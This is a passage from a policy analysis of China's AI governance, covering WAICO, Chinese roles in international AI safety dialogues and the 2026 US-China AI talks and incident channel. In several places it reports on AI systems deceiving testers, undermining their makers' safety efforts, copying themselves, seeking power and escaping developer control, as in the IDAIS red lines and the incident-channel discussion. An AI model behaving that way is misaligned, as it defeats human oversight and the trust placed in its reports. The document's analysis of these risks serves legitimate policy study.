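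Xi's second point was about risk. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for measures to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the same passage he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He didn't name the United States, but the complaint best fits American export controls. The 2023 Initiative also paired human control with freer access to technology.

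His numerical promises were all about access. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries the use of MAZU, an AI weather-warning system. Anyone can check in 2031 whether China has kept these promises. They would cost little for a country of China's size, since 5,000 places over five years is 1,000 a year for the entire developing world. At the closing ceremony, companies signed agreements for 32 AI projects in Shanghai alone, worth more than 40.9 billion yuan, or about $6 billion.

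*Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which Jiemian published in full, is the conference's closing document and its most interesting text for anyone worried about frontier AI. Four of its fifteen points deal mainly with safety or security, compared with one of thirteen items a year earlier. Point 7 restores the line on human control that the Action Plan lacked. Point 8 names frontier AI as a potential threat to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and urges the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and put guardrails on their models. Under point 9, agents should have clear limits on what they may decide and leave a traceable record. Point 10 calls for crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale", though in a passage about terrorists and criminals.

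"Prudence" in research and development comes closer to the fourth level of cooperation than anything in the Action Plan does, because it applies to building models as well as using them. But a company could claim to be prudent however fast it developed models. The companies furthest ahead in July 2026 were American, so most of the burden would have fallen on them first. The drafters also recommended, in point 5, building large computing clusters in regions rich in renewable energy.

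The chair's statement is China's summary, as host, of the views of those present, according to an account carried by the investment platform Webull. It didn't need anyone's signature. Kazakhstan or Brazil may fully agree with point 8, but neither has promised to act on it.

In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, an article for the state news agency, Yao (2026) says the passages on guardrails and agents move from general principles to concrete objects of regulation. They are more concrete. He also writes that governance cannot bind a changing technology with "fixed, unchanging rules", and praises the statement for its flexible approach. But a capability level at which both countries' developers must stop is a fairly fixed rule. Negotiators could agree to revise it every year, but between revisions it would have to hold even when a developer thought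 circumstances had changed.

The conference also produced two other action plans, the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and the International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, according to China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The cooperation plan comes from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance, according to Tanner and colleagues. Neither the conference's publicity nor the press coverage mentions a limit on frontier development in either plan, though such a limit would have been the most newsworthy feature.

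### An offer to the excluded, or a bid for influence

The case for taking WAICO at face value starts from the fact that most countries have been left out of AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%, according to figures from a UN scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues report. Yao, who is secretary-general of the Fudan centre, argues that poorer countries need the ability to choose, apply and govern AI for themselves more than they need ready-made products, and that a permanent organisation can help with this in a way that occasional projects cannot. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and said "every nation needs a seat at the table", in remarks quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation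 organization* (2026).

Governments do want help building AI capacity. In a broad UN consultation on AI governance in 2026, they were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. According to a Caixin Global (2026) summary that the outlet labels as AI-generated, Cambodia's prime minister came to Shanghai wanting broader access to advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office.

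Sceptics see a different purpose in WAICO. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, expects Beijing to use it to build agreement among friendly governments and coordinate their positions at the United Nations, so that global rules favour state control over individual liberties. He accepts that China's training and infrastructure offer its partners real opportunities, but warns that a Chinese model might censor talk of the right to protest wherever it runs. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, worry more about markets, arguing that the spread of Chinese rules would make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and more expensive for American companies to compete.

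Others doubt that WAICO will achieve much. Experts at a closed discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called it more an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They had a point about commitments, but they were wrong that few African countries had taken part, since ten of the 29 founders are African. Basu's claim in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions no longer fully holds. His broader prediction, that they would take what was useful from China without adopting its whole outlook, may well hold, and Kazakhstan's behaviour fits it.

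The two main readings differ more over Beijing's motives than over what WAICO will do. A course in Shanghai can teach an official from Lesotho something useful and also make her more comfortable with Chinese tools. SESEC compares the arrangement to the Belt and Road and leaves open whether it will produce real pluralism or just the adoption of Chinese-led standards. That caution seems right, since WAICO had not yet appointed its leaders.

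The dispute over China's motives for founding WAICO has limited bearing on mutual restraint. A government could sincerely want Lesotho to have AI and still race the United States to build the most powerful systems, and a government that only wanted votes and customers would also have founded WAICO. Suppose, for illustration, that in China's position 80% of governments willing to restrain their developers would have founded such a body, and 70% of unwilling ones. An analyst who had put the probability that Beijing is willing at 30% would then raise it to about 33%. The analyst would make this adjustment only once, because Li's proposal, Xi's speeches and the treaty are all part of a single policy.

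If suspicion of WAICO leads officials in Washington to see every Chinese safety proposal as a move to win markets, they will discount later proposals that deserve more attention. The experts whose views Tanner and colleagues summarise feared that WAICO and Pax Silica together would reinforce the view that AI governance is a contest between two blocs.

### What it could do for mutual restraint without the United States

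WAICO can't deliver mutual restraint on its own. Even if every country except the United States joined, its members would have only about a quarter of the computing power counted by the UN panel. American developers would be outside it, and the published accounts of the treaty describe no way for it to check on Chinese developers.

WAICO could be more useful after Washington and Beijing reach an agreement. If the two countries capped the training of frontier models, developers elsewhere could catch up, and a Chinese company might try to move a large training run to a data centre in a friendly country. Because WAICO's task is to align governance rules, China could use it to ask 36 other governments to adopt the same cap. Russia, Iran and Belarus would probably take such a request more seriously from Beijing than from Washington.

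Members could also warn of failures in Chinese models. Many of them will run these models in ministries, banks and power companies, and their officials may notice failures that a Chinese developer has not made public. Under the Council's existing powers, a working group could collect these reports and share them with American observers. Chinese and American negotiators would also find it easier to agree on a limit if many countries already used the same tests to measure dangerous abilities.

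Xi has promised foreign leaders AI that stays under human control, so an escape by a Chinese model would now embarrass him abroad as well as at home. This constrains Beijing a little, and would constrain it more if the treaty required members to report such an escape.

The same membership could become an obstacle, though. Most of these governments joined to get more AI, and Xi has told them that the world must prevent "new historical injustice" in the technology. They might see a Chinese–American cap as an attempt by the two leading countries to keep their lead permanently. They would be partly wrong, because a cap at the frontier would leave them free to use and develop everything below it and would give them time to narrow the gap. But Cambodia asked for advanced models, and a cap would hold back the next generation of those. Enforcing it on countries that refused to cooperate might also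 require chip restrictions, which would be hard to reconcile with the treaty's aim of an open and "non-discriminatory" environment for AI.

Washington has little reason to join now. It would have one vote in a Council where two-thirds of the members could overrule it, and the White House plan of 2025 told American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in such bodies. It could avoid the vote and the annual contribution by becoming an observer instead. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues summarise thought progress at the UN unlikely unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. WAICO could take up that subject without amending its treaty. If Beijing proposed a working group on it and invited American officials to observe, it would risk having its own companies' failures discussed in front of its main rival.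 Washington would therefore learn more from such an invitation than from another declaration on human control.

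## Chinese officials and scientists in international AI safety meetings

Chinese officials have discussed AI safety alongside American ones since November 2023, when Britain hosted the first intergovernmental summit on the subject. Chinese scientists have gone further and signed calls for governments to ban some kinds of AI system. They signed as individuals, without the state authority that a vice minister's signature carries. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which eight Chinese institutions launched in Paris in February 2025, is harder to classify because it represents China abroad but has no power over Chinese developers.

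### What the Chinese government has signed

Britain's decision to invite China to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park caused considerable controversy, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, attended and said Beijing was ready to do more to help build an international governance framework, Reuters reported in *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reported that he also sat in the government leaders' closed meetings on the second day, though nobody publicly acknowledged his presence at the time.

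China and the United States signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which acknowledges the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories promised to cooperate but accepted no limit on what anyone could build. The Chinese delegation also asked for developing countries to have a larger say in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

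At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministers' statement that included work on thresholds for severe AI risks. China did not sign. Beijing may have objected to the thresholds, or only to the process, which Western governments and their partners were running outside the United Nations. One Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai), joined Western developers in promising to publish safety frameworks with their own thresholds. It still had no full framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it two years later.

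Beijing sent a more senior figure to the Paris summit in February 2025. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi's special envoy, though his delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. China signed the closing declaration, which the United States refused to sign. Signing required less of Beijing than the Seoul statement would have, because the organisers had shifted their focus from catastrophic risk to AI's benefits. According to news reports, China and the United States both endorsed a voluntary declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

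A remark made outside the summits bears more directly on mutual restraint. Ding Xuexiang, another vice premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the remark. It is a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that fears superhuman AI would kill everyone. Ding described the race as a danger, which is how a government in an assurance game would see it. He offered to discuss "robust rules" at the United Nations, but didn't say that China would slow down if others did.

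Beijing prefers to hold such talks at the UN. In July 2023 its ambassador there, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan, served on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, according to Concordia AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views. China had called for both in the Action Plan in July 2025, and supported them again in the chair's statement from Shanghai in July 2026. The United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

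A panel that both governments trusted could settle factual disputes about dangerous capabilities before negotiations began. But neither UN body can limit anyone's training runs, so a government's support for them is weak evidence that it would accept such limits.

### How the scientists' dialogues work

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The conveners were Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum runs the meetings with local hosts. Participants talk in private for a few days, agree on a statement and sign it.

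The scientists also present their conclusions to senior officials. After the Beijing meeting in March 2024, senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, according to the organisers, IDAIS, in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks from AI*. The scientists met senior officials again in Shanghai in July 2025. The organisers don't name the officials, and the enthusiasm they reported doesn't commit any ministry to anything.

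The Chinese signatories are well connected. They include Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Zhipu's chief executive and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, signed in Beijing. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, signed in Shanghai. The published lists contain no serving Chinese minister or regulator.

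### From red lines to deception

At Ditchley, the scientists warned that future AI "may escape human control altogether" and asked governments to "rein in reckless competition", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They became much more specific in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

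- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

To enforce these lines, the scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line, and countries that failed an international audit of their rules would lose access to global markets. The scientists also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

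IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from its meeting in Venice six months later, proposes "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. A developer whose model passed such a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design was safe. States could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further. Governments would also fund research into verification through audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips, so that one state might eventually check another's claims.

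The Venice proposal comes closest to mutual restraint. If the United States and China both adopted it, training would stop in either country whenever experts weren't satisfied, and each government would have some way to check on the other. But the signatories did not specify the thresholds or say what one country should do while another refused to join.

The scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 focused their statement on deception by AI systems. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had described the risks largely as future ones, but in this one the scientists declared that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' safety efforts. The signatories called for safety assurance from developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and red lines that an international body could help verify.

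The Shanghai red lines restrict how AI systems behave, whereas several of the Beijing ones restrict their abilities. Under a ban on misbehaviour, a developer can keep making its model more capable while trying to train the misbehaviour out. A ban on an ability could force the developer to stop making the model more capable. The Shanghai version is therefore easier for companies and governments to accept, but would restrain them less.

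The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Participants warned that within a year people with very little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have now, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They also mentioned loss of control among the broader challenges ahead. Washington and Beijing should find it easier to agree about the threat from criminals and terrorists than about the threat they pose to each other. But they could respond to criminal and terrorist misuse by guarding their most powerful models more closely while continuing to build stronger ones.

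### Joint research and Hinton's visit

Chinese scientists have also helped write two international documents about the state of the science. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, the Singapore Consensus came out of a 2025 conference and reflects the priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. Its lead authors include Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin. It identifies AI safety research that rivals could agree is worth doing, such as better methods for evaluating systems and building trustworthy ones. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on how to assess the risk of losing control. Agreeing on a research agenda is a form of sharing safety knowledge, the least demanding level of cooperation.

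The International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned, reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat on the advisory panel for the first full edition, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. For the next edition, 29 nations and three international bodies each nominated a panel member, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Nominating a panel member therefore doesn't commit a government to the report's findings.

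Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI and now warns about its dangers, took the scientists' case to Chinese officials in July 2025. He signed the Shanghai statement, gave a keynote speech at the World AI Conference and met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. He later told Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, that AI "must remain under human control" and that it was a promising area for cooperation. Concordia AI thinks this was Hinton's first visit to China and that he probably raised loss of control in private, as he had in public. The official accounts don't specify which risks he and the officials discussed.

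Chen's published remarks about balancing development with safety were generic enough to have come from any Chinese official. Shanghai also has ambitions in AI safety, so a photograph with a Nobel laureate is useful to it. Yao said at the time that the city could become one of the world's most important centres for safety governance, according to Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. The meetings are good evidence that senior officials will listen to warnings about runaway AI, but weak evidence that the warnings have changed their minds.

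### An AI safety institute without a staff

Britain and the United States founded government AI safety institutes after Bletchley, and other countries followed. China stayed outside the network that these institutes formed, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes. CnAISDA was its answer. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists the founders:

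- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking;
- three AI research institutes, namely the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry.

No single agency publicly backs the association, CnAISDA. Fu Ying said it had government support, and in July 2025 an official at the National Development and Reform Commission became the first official to confirm this publicly. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order.

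Singer and colleagues concluded that the association's main function was to represent China abroad and that the government probably supported it mostly to take part in global discussions. The association has no authority over laboratories, so it can't tell a foreign government whether Alibaba or DeepSeek has kept a promise. It could still pass on questions to member institutions that test models, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory.

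CnAISDA's output has been modest. At the 2025 World AI Conference it hosted the first main session devoted to safety, where CAICT released an updated version of the voluntary company commitments of December 2024. Five more companies signed, bringing the total to 22. The signatories promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and join international discussions, but the new text didn't define those risks and dropped the earlier references to AI agents and robots. A year later CnAISDA held a closed workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including members of American, British and Singaporean delegations. Chinese researchers presented benchmarks and evaluation methods.

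CnAISDA has not publicly described any test run jointly with a foreign institute. Singapore worked with BAAI, rather than with CnAISDA, on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. American institutions would find such work harder because BAAI is on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist.

Geopolitechs expected the new world AI organisation, WAICO, to replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety work abroad. That had not happened by July 2026, when CnAISDA held its workshop and still claimed to represent China. WAICO's treaty gives it little role in frontier safety, so Beijing has some use for both.

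### Which phrases reached official texts

If the scientists influence policy, traces of their language should turn up in government documents. Several later official phrases do resemble theirs.

| What scientists wrote or said | Later official wording |
|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023: governments should "rein in reckless competition" | Ding Xuexiang, January 2025: warning about "reckless competition among countries" |
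| Beijing, March 2024: register models above computing or capability thresholds; no self-copying or power-seeking | Framework 1.0, September 2024: register systems above "a certain threshold"; AI may copy itself and seek power |
| Venice, September 2024: AI safety is a "global public good" | Action Plan, July 2025: AI is "an international public good" |
| Zheng Nanning, July 2025: self-improving AI could exceed "human forecasts and control" | Framework 3.0, September 2026: self-improvement may exceed human foresight and control |
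| Beijing, March 2024: red lines on self-copying and autonomous cyberattacks | Export-control draft, October 2026: ban on exporting AI that is good at replicating itself or executing malicious code |

Version 1.0 of the Framework closely parallels the dialogues in both the danger it describes and the remedy it proposes. But the ideas weren't unique to the dialogues. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already required reports on models above a computing threshold, and researchers elsewhere were testing whether models could copy themselves. TC260 could have taken the same points from the US government.

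The phrase "public good" changed meaning between the scientists' work and the Action Plan. Xue Lan led the drafting of a July 2024 paper on AI safety as a global public good, two months before the Venice meeting. The scientists meant that every country benefits when one makes AI safer, so all should contribute. The Action Plan applies the phrase to AI itself, which supports China's argument for wider access to the technology. This usage omits the shared responsibility for safety, which is the part relevant to restraint.

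The best-known official phrase, keeping AI "under human control", is older than the dialogues. It appeared in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which came out 13 days before the scientists met at Ditchley. Singer and colleagues note that an advisory committee to the science ministry, chaired by Xue, had already included the same demand in a set of ethical norms in 2021. According to MIRI, Xi used nearly identical words in Shanghai in July 2026 and added that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Within five years, the top leader was using an expert committee's phrase in his speeches, but there was still no test of whether a developer complied with it.

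In April 2025, the Politburo called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response." Singer and colleagues suggest that this language may reflect the CnAISDA group's thinking. It is weaker evidence of the group's influence than it seems, because Zhang Jun had already asked for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" at the Security Council in July 2023, and Chinese officials use similar terms for earthquakes and epidemics.

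CnAISDA's own founding initiative borrows much more directly, unsurprisingly, since many of the same people were involved. Its English text calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines", as the Venice statement does, and for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. The Chinese version asks only for early warning (预警) of such systems, without mentioning thresholds. Foreign readers therefore saw a more demanding proposal than Chinese officials did.

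Red lines have had less success in official diplomacy. The chair's statement of the 2026 World AI Conference refers to a "bottom line of security" but does not list forbidden capabilities. The export-control draft comes closest to the Beijing statement and would be binding, but it covers only exports.

### Do these scientists have the leadership's ear?

Some of these scientists clearly have access to China's top leaders. Xi wrote a public letter to Yao praising his scientific work. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, he told the World AI Conference that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control, and that rushing to deploy it would probably weaken human oversight. According to Concordia AI, this was his first public statement on the subject. It is not publicly known whether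 he gave the Politburo the same warning.

Scientists with access to Chinese leaders do not necessarily influence policy. Xi's letter didn't endorse Yao's fears, and the Politburo's study session stressed applications and self-reliance. Geopolitechs argued in September 2025 that many academic debates about AI governance had little effect on policy, because the government had become much more cautious than the professors about new rules. Singer and colleagues are more hopeful, but still call the CnAISDA group's view a minority position in Chinese AI policy.

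The Chinese scientists whom foreigners hear from may also be unrepresentative. Western organisers tend to invite those who share their worries, and Beijing has reason to let them travel, because they make China look responsible while Beijing gives up little. When 16 Chinese scientific societies issued an initiative on AI governance in April 2026, its language was much closer to the Foreign Ministry's. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*, the societies opposed "technological hegemony" and "exclusive 'small circles'". Xinhua's account mentions security as a baseline requirement but does not mention loss of control.

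The selection objection is a strong reason not to treat Yao or Xue as typical of Chinese scientists, but a weaker reason to think their concern is staged. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Fu Ying has publicly disagreed with Bengio by defending open-source AI as easier to inspect, so she doesn't simply repeat what her Western colleagues want to hear, though her position also suits Chinese companies.

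Statements aimed at Chinese readers are more useful evidence because they weren't meant to impress foreigners. After the Third Plenum in July 2024, a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that China needed research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. The Framework's warnings about self-improving AI were also aimed mainly at a domestic audience. Concern about loss of control has therefore spread beyond the few scientists who attend dialogues abroad, although a state-affiliated think tank still ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority.

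The scientists' proposals would be much stronger evidence that mutual restraint is possible if a Chinese regulator adopted one that would slow a domestic laboratory. The Venice proposal for expert approval before further training is a good candidate because it would cover models that companies use only internally, which China's current filing rules do not.

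## Talks between the US and Chinese governments

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI with each other since May 2024. By late November 2026 they had agreed to discuss its risks regularly, to set up a channel for serious incidents and, according to the US, to keep people involved in major military decisions. They had not announced any limit on how capable either country's AI systems could become.

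| Date and place | Result | Form | Level of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | One exchange of views on AI risks | Separate statements | Sharing safety knowledge, barely |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's written account | Banning a particular use |
| May 2026, Beijing | Plan to start AI talks | Remarks by the US Treasury secretary | Sharing safety knowledge, as an intention |
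| 20–23 September 2026, New York and Washington | First session of a new AI dialogue | Statements by officials | Sharing safety knowledge |
| 24–25 September 2026, Washington | Further dialogue and an incident channel | Two parallel written texts | Sharing safety knowledge; warning of incidents |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans stay involved in major military operations | The Treasury secretary's spoken account | Banning a particular use, if both sides mean the same thing |

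### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their officials would discuss AI. Those officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on the technology. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

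The two presidents made more progress when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, agreeing that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting, and it describes one use of AI specifically enough that a government could break it. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, treats it as the forerunner of the understanding reached in Shenzhen.

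The understanding also required little sacrifice from either government. The United States had already made human control of nuclear use its own policy in 2022, and a Chinese leader has little reason to let a machine start a nuclear war without his approval. Neither side gained any way to inspect the other's command systems. The understanding is decent evidence that Beijing will put a specific AI promise in writing, but weak evidence that it would do so if the promise meant giving up something it valued.

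### The quiet of 2025 and the Beijing summit

The official AI talks did not resume in 2025. Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn to try to calm a trade war. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) begins its list of Chinese commitments with those on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers.

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) recounts that a memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. American officials were also worried about AI built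 by their own companies, above all Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities.

During the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would start talking and would draw up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Both governments could easily share that aim, since it didn't require either to build less AI. The Greek site Insider.gr, in *Μπέσεντ: Συνομιλούμε με Κίνα* (2026), reported that the governments had signed a protocol on AI, but the remarks it quotes describe one they still planned to create.

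Bessent added that constructive talks were possible because the United States was ahead, and he doubted that the same discussions would be happening if China were far ahead. This fits Jervis's point that a state with a comfortable margin can take more risks for cooperation. Although the lead makes restraint safer for the United States, Trump has treated it as something that talks or a slowdown might waste.

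### A dialogue inside the trade talks

The Chinese government said little in advance. When an Agence France-Presse reporter asked on 7 September whether AI talks would take place within weeks, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides kept in touch on the subject, according to Phoenix Television's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026).

On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng for several hours at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. They discussed AI, tariffs and critical minerals. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents, including ones that affect national security. He also said the two leading AI powers needed to be more open with each other. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the AI discussion had not touched on American export controls, according to *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」* (2026),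 a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during this eighth round of trade consultations, as the Party-run Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Four days later, the ministry named He and Bessent, who lead the trade talks, as responsible for the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Some reports called the session planned for November the first, but the ministry's account contradicts this, and both governments' texts call it the "next" exchange.

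Having the trade negotiators handle AI has advantages. He Lifeng and Bessent meet often and have the authority to make bargains, which the officials in Geneva largely lacked. They could also help work out terms if Beijing wanted access to chips in exchange for limits on frontier AI, though Greer's remark suggests they had not begun to. Chips are the most obvious thing Washington could offer, and Beijing has complained about American controls in its AI documents since 2023. The two governments can discuss AI's dangers without talking about chips, but they will struggle to negotiate restraint that way.

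The disadvantage is that a trade dispute over soybeans or rare earths could interrupt talks about runaway AI. Trade negotiators also usually don't know how to judge whether a model has evaded its developers' controls, so they would need technical staff from elsewhere.

### One agreement in two texts

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier AI development to slow. Before the visit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also," according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

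Xi spoke more favourably of safety than Trump did, but his remarks are consistent with Trump's claim about China's position. A government can promise human control of AI while opposing any new limits on it, and Xi proposed no limits in the remarks quoted in news reports. He did call for continued dialogue and joint work against the misuse of AI.

The governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

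| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

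The two governments' accounts are the same in substance, but the White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both use "AI" throughout. Beijing either did not agree to the term or agreed but did not use it in its own documents.

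Trump's officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI, while safety researchers use it for systems far more capable than people. A reader who knows the researchers' usage might think Washington had opened talks about the most extreme risk. Under that stricter meaning, the channel would cover no incidents until such a system existed. As with *anquan*, the safest guide to what officials mean is the risk they name. Bessent has named uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors as possible subjects, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

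Neither text defines an incident, says who would run the channel, or specifies what either government would have to do after a warning. Trump told reporters on 26 September that he and Xi hadn't spent much time on AI, and that most of that time had gone on his change of name. He also said that the United States would not slow down and, because it was so far ahead, would rather not work more closely with China. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported the remarks in *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*.

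By ruling out American restraint in public, Trump gave even a willing Chinese government little reason to hold back.

### What an incident channel needs

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison slightly overstates the channel's usefulness, because a president knows when his own forces have launched a missile but may not know when a company's model has broken into a foreign computer. Detecting such incidents is harder than setting up a line to discuss them.

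The first requirement is mandatory reporting by companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major developers to report serious incidents. China's 2025 rule on reporting cybersecurity incidents provides part of such a system, but it may not cover a model that deceives its testers without attacking a network. The US order on reporting safety tests, which Trump revoked, would have been only a partial substitute, because a model can pass its tests and escape later.

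The governments also need to agree on which AI incidents to tell each other about. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer alerts and expose fewer secrets. But it would miss an agent that escaped and did no damage, and researchers worried about loss of control would most want governments to share that kind of warning.

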